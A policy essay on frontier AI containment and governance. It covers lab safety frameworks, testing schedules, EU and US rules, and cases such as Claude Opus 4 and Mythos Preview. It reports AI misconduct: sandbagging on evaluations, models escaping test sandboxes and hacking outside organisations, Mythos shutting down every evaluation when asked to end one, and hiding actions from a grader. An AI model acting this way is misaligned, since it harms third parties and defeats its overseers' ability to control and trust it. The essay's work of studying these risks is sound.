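Among company safety frameworks, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) most clearly required the company to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could make the case that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 this way in May 2025 because it could not make that case. Before the 2024 policy, it had used tests chosen in advance to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or react too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

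OpenAI's framework gives its Safety Advisory Group more freedom. The group may conclude from all the evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, even if no single test settles the matter, but it does not have to. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. A more definite response to sandbagging is to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried. This resembles precautionary classification, but OpenAI lists it as a possible response, not a firm requirement.

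#### Too much discretion, or too little

Under a precautionary rule, someone has to decide how high a chance of danger is acceptable. Model 5 still had a 9% chance of being dangerous after a clean simulation. A developer that tolerates 5% would keep it under strict containment, while one that uses the 22% break-even probability could relax containment. If the rule only requires the model to be "sufficiently far" from the threshold, both developers can claim to have followed it.

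A strict figure creates the opposite problem. A 5% tolerance has the same effect as the top-of-range rule, so model 5 fails, and every stronger model after it probably will too. Strict containment may be right for all of them, but the classification no longer distinguishes a model slightly above the threshold from one far beyond it. Staff also have less reason to test carefully if no realistic result can change the classification.

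In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it wanted. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Doing the required work before settling the classification is sensible when the work is a report. It is harder to justify when the work is an expensive rebuild of the research environment, although that is when developers most need such a rule.

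Anthropic's current policy no longer has a general rule that an unclear test result counts as crossing a threshold, but some thresholds are still defined cautiously. The sabotage threshold applies as soon as models could plausibly do the damage it describes. The research threshold can apply when Anthropic expects the pace of AI progress to double, even if it has not yet observed this.

Anthropic used that second provision in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the research threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than because of its current models. This is a rare case of a developer's rule taking effect before the capability has appeared. Benchmark results would have been too slow, since they measure research that is already finished.

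But outsiders cannot check a finding like this the way they can check a test result. According to Zinner, the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models. A developer that relies on its expectations could at least publish the probability it used and the result that would change its mind.

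### From computing power to the calendar

Early frameworks used effective compute and elapsed time to decide when to test. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required a new round of tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of improvements from other methods, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies included the three-month condition because work done after pretraining can improve a model with little extra compute.

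Anthropic also intended its tests to give a warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold interval, a model that narrowly passed one round should not have become dangerous before the next. In the worked example, a sixfold increase adds about 1.01 to the log-odds, so the alarm for a 60% threshold would be at about 35%, compared with 41% for the fourfold interval alone. Model 4, which scored 35%, would have been almost exactly at that level.

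In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict capability that precisely. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but noted that it might need numerical predictions later. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

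The October 2024 policy replaced the buffer with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model. It kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the time limit from three months to six. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and said the three-month limit had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. The new policy also dropped a rule that testers should use 1% of computing power for elicitation.

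The February 2026 rewrite replaced the schedule with risk reports every three to six months and extra analyses of individual models. Google DeepMind also moved from fixed multiples towards early-warning tests, with an alert level that allows for progress before the next round of testing.

#### What the companies gave up

A major advantage of the old trigger was that a developer knows how much computation it has used without running the model. Staff could schedule the next test before training began, and nobody could postpone it by arguing that the model did not seem much better. Anthropic must now produce an extra analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has analysed. It therefore needs some evidence of what the model can do before it can decide whether the extra analysis is required.

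Effective compute is hard to calculate for reinforcement learning. Under a rule with a six-month time limit, a jump like the one in OpenAI's hacking scores in 2025 could happen between two rounds of tests unless the fourfold condition triggered a test first.

Using the calendar has the opposite weakness, because more progress happens between reports when research speeds up. In an example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, but would grow 81-fold if the rate of progress doubled. Over six months, growth would be ninefold instead of threefold. In the worked example, the alarm level would have to fall from about 45% to about 30% to give the same warning. Anthropic now expects the rate of progress to double, so a fixed interval of up to six months looks too long for deciding on containment. Testing after a set increase in computation, a set time or a major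 change of method, whichever comes first, would be safer.

### Criticisms and the developers' replies

#### Thresholds that are hard to apply

Anthropic has redefined its research threshold twice since the February rewrite. In April 2026 it clarified that the threshold refers to a doubling in the speed of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy's record of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

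After the July change, AI models could be doing most of Anthropic's research, with wide access to its systems, and the threshold would still not apply if other sources of progress slowed down at the same time. Anthropic defined the threshold this way because it wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. But a slowdown elsewhere doesn't change what a model can do or reach, which determines whether it needs tighter containment.

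Even a clear definition can be hard to apply near the threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of 2. METR's review found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and Zinner recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by July. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so applying a rule with serious consequences at exactly 2 will depend on judgment.

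Anthropic replies that more exact rules have not worked well. It found lists of required controls too rigid, and it does not think anyone can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a future threshold. It therefore prefers to set out what a developer must be able to argue, for example that thieves could not use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe. It accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge. This approach is reasonable for distant thresholds but less convincing for containment during a test, where a developer can set fairly exact rules, such as requiring that the sandbox have no internet access and that someone be watching.

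#### Tests tied to release

OpenAI requires its standard automated tests before deployment, and the models covered include every frontier model it plans to release. Anthropic publishes a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, when it releases a model. These arrangements come too late for dangers that arise while a company is training a model or its staff are using it.

Both companies have begun to act earlier than their frameworks require. Anthropic's August risk report describes the company's review before internal deployment, which its policy does not require, and includes notes on unreleased models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it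 for research into making later models more capable.

Two weeks is long enough for automated benchmarks and many tests of particular skills, going by the Frontier Model Forum's estimates, but it is probably too short for a trial with novices or thorough fine-tuning. The waiting period in the rule Lotz describes allows time for testing, but the next step does not depend on the results. The rule also applies only to capability research, so staff can use the model for other work.

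Anthropic may extend this approach. In an October roadmap, it planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company thought rules against deploying dangerous models might not be enough without rules on the pace of research.

#### Rules that the developer can rewrite

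Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter or clearer, but others removed promises that would have helped in choosing containment in advance. In the first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, explaining that capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. But OpenAI's trouble with its Critical standard shows why it helps to have the next set of rules ready early.

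In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from stronger recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their models are safe and Anthropic cannot yet make equally strong ones. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds, so these promises may rarely take effect.

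OpenAI also allows itself to lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic (2026) presented its February rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main defence was that overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, it argued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the strongest models.

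This argument has some merit for decisions about release, since withholding a model achieves little if a similar one is already public. It is much weaker for containment, because a model that escapes from Anthropic's sandbox does just as much damage even if a competitor's sandbox is worse. Competition makes the delay harder for a company to accept, but apparently not impossible. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment, without waiting for competitors to do the same.

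Some internal checks limit how freely the companies can change or ignore their rules. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must also publish each new version with a record of what changed, but it can do so on the day the version takes effect, which gives outsiders no chance to object beforehand. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected violation or request a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendations.

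Companies also need people to carry out the rules. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. OpenAI's framework assigns the main decisions to the advisory group and company leaders, so outsiders could not have told from reading it whether the team still existed.

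Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators and give them access like that of employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Unlike readers of a published report, they could see whether staff follow the company's safety rules while a model is still in development, but they could not stop the company from changing those rules. Amodei also wants legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators.

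## What the law requires before capabilities are known

Companies can't loosen legal requirements as they can their own safety frameworks. Since 2025, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate the most advanced models, mainly by requiring developers to write down how they manage risks and to report serious incidents. They have set few rules for containing untested models.

| Instrument | Legal force in December 2026 | Duties before release or for internal use | Containment |
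|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Tests and security throughout development, but coverage of models never meant for sale is disputed | Lists security measures, which developers can replace with equivalents |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published plan and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Left to the developer's plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's | Left to the developer's plan |
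| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Risk assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits | Left to the developer's plan |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Incident reports, except for structured testing | A means of stopping the model |

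### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had not signed as of May 2026 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

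The Act's duties have applied to these developers since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

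The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. It also requires lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that the developer can define by time, training computation, stage of development or the tools the model has. This is close to the checkpoint testing in the worked example, except that each developer chooses and justifies its own trigger points. For example, one developer might test every time training computation doubles, and another only when pretraining ends.

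The Code is stricter on forecasting than the company frameworks. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they must state their assumptions. They must also apply a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments, though the Code does not set its size. Samwald and colleagues give weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments as examples of what to consider in setting it. In the worked example, considering past accuracy favours the wide range based on past errors over the narrow one from the fit alone.

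Signatories may continue to develop or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they have to act before continuing. They may therefore have to strengthen containment based on a forecast alone.

The security measures come closest to a legal standard for containment. Signatories must protect unreleased weights against outside attackers, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They must also guard against insiders, including AI models. The listed measures include a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, background checks on staff, and sandboxes to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out. Signatories can use other measures that achieve the same aim.

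But the Code does not specify how strong the sandbox must be or whether the model inside may have internet access. The stated aim is to keep the weights in, so a sandbox that kept them in but let the model attack another company might still comply.

The ordering problem also affects the Code's security requirements. Developers may add security measures in stages as a model's capabilities increase, and they need none of the Code's measures for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Both provisions assume that the developer knows how capable the model is. An untested model should not qualify for the exemption, but the Code does not explicitly exclude it.

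The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, addresses the risks that testing creates. Evaluators should get the model version with the fewest safeguards, and developers must take "appropriate" security measures while evaluators use it. The Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as Anthropic's experimental waiting period. That gives evaluators time to do the work properly, but the developer still decides what containment is appropriate during testing.

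#### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In the Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, Zhang Ying (2026) argues that a model that escapes during internal testing may therefore fall outside the rules. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, suggest otherwise for internal use, since they call for models with systemic risk always to be subject to the relevant obligations.

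Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes at least four readings of the Act that could cover internal deployment. For example, a company that provides an AI system to its own staff in the EU might count as putting it into service. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) also finds several possible routes to coverage, but notes that key boundaries remain untested. These readings fit a coding agent used by thousands of employees better than a capability test run by a few researchers.

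The uncertainty matters less when the developer plans to sell the model. The developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and the Code covers development before release. The gap is larger for models that the developer never intends to sell or has not yet decided to sell.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, which raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

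Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. A developer deciding on containment would be unwise to count on an incident not being reportable, because it cannot know in advance whether a regulator will accept that the model was only a prototype.

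### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) recounts. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include harm from developing, storing or using a model, as well as from deploying it.

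The timing of the duties is narrower than that definition. A developer can wait to publish its main report on a new model until the day it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. The developer's own staff may have used the model for months by then.

SB 53 applies before a model's release through the developer's published framework, which must explain how the company secures unreleased weights and governs internal use, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. The framework must also cover the risk of a model getting around oversight. Developers must review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. That wording probably covers giving all staff a coding agent, but not the reinforcement learning run that produced the agent or the earlier test of its hacking ability.

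Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send it every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The jump in OpenAI's hacking scores in 2025 took only three months, so a summary could be badly out of date before the next one arrived. The state usually learns about a containment decision from these summaries after the developer has made it.

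The framework has some legal force, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own rules. This also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to keeping every untested model offline could face a fine for one exception, but a violation is much harder to prove if it has only promised "appropriate" isolation.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training. A developer can calculate this total without running the model, so it is a useful trigger for rules that must apply before testing. But computation is an increasingly poor guide to capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 reportedly fell below the threshold, so a threshold meant to identify the most dangerous models could miss some of them.

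New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use to California's law, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The main difference for a developer is how quickly it must report critical safety incidents. New York will require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Zhang notes that the law names development as a trigger for regulation, although its core disclosure duties still depend on deployment. Auditors could therefore influence containment indirectly by checking whether a developer followed its own plan while training a model. These checks would usually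 come months later, and a model developed in 2027 might have a successor before the first audit begins.

### How OpenAI applies these duties

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It serves as the company's framework under California law and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

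The legal document covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that they circumvent oversight, which is the specific internal risk named in SB 53. This part of the framework would not cover an employee who misused an unreleased model to help make a weapon, even though the model could be just as dangerous in that employee's hands.

OpenAI's approach to lighter tests is also looser than the Code suggests. Signatories are supposed to keep testing at set trigger points, but OpenAI says it may test "from time to time". It gives two examples: when it releases an updated model, and when there is reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The first comes at the end of development and the second requires someone to already have evidence, so neither guarantees a test halfway through a training run. The public version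 also gives no estimate of when OpenAI will reach the next risk tier, although the full version sent to the AI Office may include one.

OpenAI promises to run models in sandboxes and restrict outgoing connections by default. It also encrypts unreleased weights and can require several people to approve access to them. These measures are concrete and apply before anyone knows what a model can do. But the framework does not specify who can make an exception to the default, or what must replace it during a test. Seven weeks after the framework's publication, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment.

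The framework is more cautious about classification. OpenAI reports that it has classified models as a precaution, even without direct evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. The laws do not clearly require this, so a developer can exceed the legal minimum and still describe its practice in a document meant to satisfy regulators.

### Federal commitments and the Kill Switch bill

Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI by July 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). President Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

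Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. If they cover training and testing, they could become the first common American standard for containing models that have not yet been assessed, though a company could ignore them without breaking the law.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. After a "covered incident", developers would have 15 days to report it, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to act. Defying an order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day.

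The bill's covered incidents include sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitor, and pursuing a goal the developer did not intend, but only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption limits both the reporting duty and the emergency power, because both depend on the same definition. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an event identical to the Hugging Face break-in would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

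A law that does not require companies to report breakouts during capability tests has a serious gap, because these breakouts provide some of the best evidence that containment is too weak. If a company does not report one, others may repeat its mistake, and the government may not learn that the model is dangerous until after release.

The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could claim that the exemption ends once the model gets out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a developer could reply that the test was still running. The sponsors had little chance to consider this case when drafting it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the intruders.

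Some exemption is justified because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and a duty to report every case would overwhelm officials with harmless ones and might discourage testing. An exemption only for behaviour that stays inside the test environment would be better. Astra's malicious actions in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation would then not need to be reported. If a company had run the institute's tests in which agents acted against real people and organisations, it would have to report them.

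The bill also applies only to companies that offer the technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A model that only the developer's staff can use might therefore not be covered, even if the company sells other models. Congress would need to close this gap too if it wanted the shutdown requirement to protect people during development.

### Whether the law should set a minimum

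The main argument for a legal minimum is that outsiders bear most of the harm when containment fails, so a company that weighs only its own losses may contain a model too weakly. A law could require stronger containment. It would also apply to competitors, so a careful company would not fall as far behind them by accepting the delay that stronger containment causes.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic took them offline for all customers. In *AI already too powerful*, Lieu calls this use of export controls improvisation with a blunt trade instrument and writes that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The same reasoning applies to containment, because officials can decide calmly what an untested model may access if they do so before it has accessed anything.

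Opponents can reply that a uniform minimum would waste money on weak models. In the example, strict containment cost $20 million, but for a model with a 5% chance of being above the threshold, it would prevent an expected loss of only $4.5 million. A fixed list of controls could also become outdated, and companies might do no more than it requires. The EU Code avoids some of these problems by allowing equivalent measures, but that flexibility makes it harder to tell whether a developer has complied.

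Enforcement is another problem. Christoph describes the EU unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Regulators who cannot inspect a research cluster may only check documents about it. Badly designed rules could also make testing less safe if a developer avoided thorough elicitation because a high score would bring stricter requirements.

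These objections are strong against requiring maximum containment for every new model, but much weaker against requiring a minimum for the riskiest work. A law could set conditions for any large developer that runs a model with its refusals removed and with tools that execute code. The developer would have to keep the model off the internet unless a named person approves an exception, monitor every run, and be able to stop it quickly. These conditions don't depend on knowing the model's capabilities. In the worked example, once a company has built the environment, using it for another model costs so little that it is worthwhile even at a 5% chance of danger.

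Meeting such a minimum would not show that containment was strong enough for a particular model. Developers would still need forecasts and staged tests to decide when to go beyond it, and inspectors would need direct access to the systems to check that isolation and monitoring worked.

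## Decisions made under uncertainty in 2025 and 2026

No law set a specific level of containment for models that might be dangerous, so Anthropic and OpenAI had to choose one themselves in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 their main concern was that someone might use a released model to help make a biological weapon. By the summer of 2026 they also had to consider that a model under test might attack other organisations' computers without anyone asking it to.

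### Precaution in 2025

#### Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People who had only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high.

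Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was only slightly below 2.8, and it would have been about 2.9 if the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%. Other results conflicted. The model scored 83% on one long virology task, above the 80% Anthropic considered a sign of dangerous capability. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold of 27, and every participant in the planning trial made critical mistakes.

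Anthropic had released all its earlier models under its AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) protections, which include trained refusals and defences against opportunistic theft of the weights. ASL-3 adds classifiers that block dangerous answers and more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a government. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, which gives the company a chance to notice.

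Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive chose ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because they could not rule out that the model needed it. They kept the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic had begun preparing the stronger protections before it had a model that required them. This made the precaution much easier to take, since the company did not have to choose between a long delay and a release with weak safeguards.

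Anthropic also accounted for the possibility that tests could underestimate the model's capabilities. It tested several versions during training, including some without refusals, and based its assessment on the highest score of any version. However, the precaution applied to the release, and by the time Anthropic announced it, staff had already been running versions without refusals.

Anthropic said at the time that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It was still using them in 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 under the same standard. That was reasonable for a stronger model, but it does not show whether Opus 4 had needed them.

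#### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, the company's definition of High capability in biology. But its earlier models were already close to that level, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it.

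Judging a new model only by how much it differs from the last one is risky. A company that did so could release a long series of models, find little change each time, and never strengthen its safeguards.

Outside tests gave some support for caution. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave the model ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The model answered four correctly, while OpenAI's older o3 averaged 1.5. The two models performed about equally well on tasks that did not depend on combining many sources. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could save experienced researchers days of work, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced attacker back months.

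Some of these tests probably understated what the model could do. During SecureBio's work, the model began answering after a single short step of reasoning instead of searching and running code at length, and its scores fell below o3's. Low scores obtained this way are weak evidence of what the model can do when it works properly, so OpenAI was right not to treat them as reassuring.

OpenAI classified the model as High and turned on the corresponding safeguards. These included refusals of suspicious requests and a system that flagged potentially unsafe ones for expert review (Fortune, 2025). These safeguards did more to prevent misuse than theft. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review from the website AI Safety Claims Analysis published a week after the release, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had also implemented the security controls for a High model. Without those controls, a thief could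 have taken a copy of the model and removed its refusals.

OpenAI found no decisive evidence in the following weeks. When it released GPT-5 that August, it gave the reasoning version the same precautionary classification, in almost the same words.

#### What a laboratory trial found

In February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provided much better evidence on whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 (77 people). Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant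 was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is too small to be meaningful. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

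AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

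#### Whether the precaution was unnecessary

The trial included Opus 4 without its safety classifiers, so its results bear on Anthropic's decision. Even the top of the estimated range, 2.62, is below the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. This suggests the company could have released Opus 4 with weaker protections and novices would have gained little from it in the laboratory. The planning trial had made the model look more useful, probably because writing a plan doesn't require the manual skill that laboratory work does.

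But the two ratios measure different things. Anthropic compared marks for written plans, while Hong and colleagues compared how often people succeeded at practical tasks. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, stages at which a model might help an attacker. ChatGPT agent was not among the models they listed, so the trial is weaker evidence about OpenAI's decision. SecureBio had found that the agent was strongest at finding and combining obscure sources, a new ability.

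The trial was also too small to rule out a worrying effect. So few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose a developer had put the chance that its model doubled those odds at 31%, the same as the forecast for model 5. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a trial that found no effect would lower that chance only to about 23%, still just above the 22% at which strict containment was justified in the worked example. If the developer had instead started with a 31% chance of a tripling, the same result would lower it to about 11%, and strict containment would no longer be justified.

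Participants may not have used the models to their full capability. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. A determined attacker might practise for months or build better software around the model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, both for reasons like these and because newer models and tools may be more helpful.

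Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide before the trial's results were available. The participants started work in June 2025, a month after Anthropic released Opus 4, and the results came out eight months later. Experts overestimated how much the models would help. They forecast that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The precaution may have been stricter than necessary, but it was reasonable given what the companies knew. Its drawbacks were also modest. Anthropic reported that it moderately increased computing costs and blocked some legitimate questions, and the company gained practice with protections that it expected to need soon.

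### A one-day review of Claude Mythos Preview

Precautions taken in 2025 mainly concerned release, but in February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its own staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors. Staff wanted to use it as a coding agent, with access to company systems, before anyone had finished assessing it.

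*Section 4a*, an online summary of the model's system card, describes a new step in which Anthropic kept the model out of its agent tools for 24 hours while specialists tested its behaviour. The specialists ran about a dozen quick checks at the same time. They tested whether the model would try to copy its own weights, looked for signs that it was deliberately underperforming on dangerous-capability tests, and replayed a week of real requests from staff to see how it would respond. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February.

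Mythos Preview's later record was less reassuring. Anthropic's system card describes rare, highly capable reckless actions. In one, someone asked the model to end a single evaluation, and it shut down every evaluation running on the system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. A final pre-release assessment would therefore have come too late to prevent them. In one training episode, the model reasoned about how to hide its actions from a grader, but this did not appear in its written reasoning.

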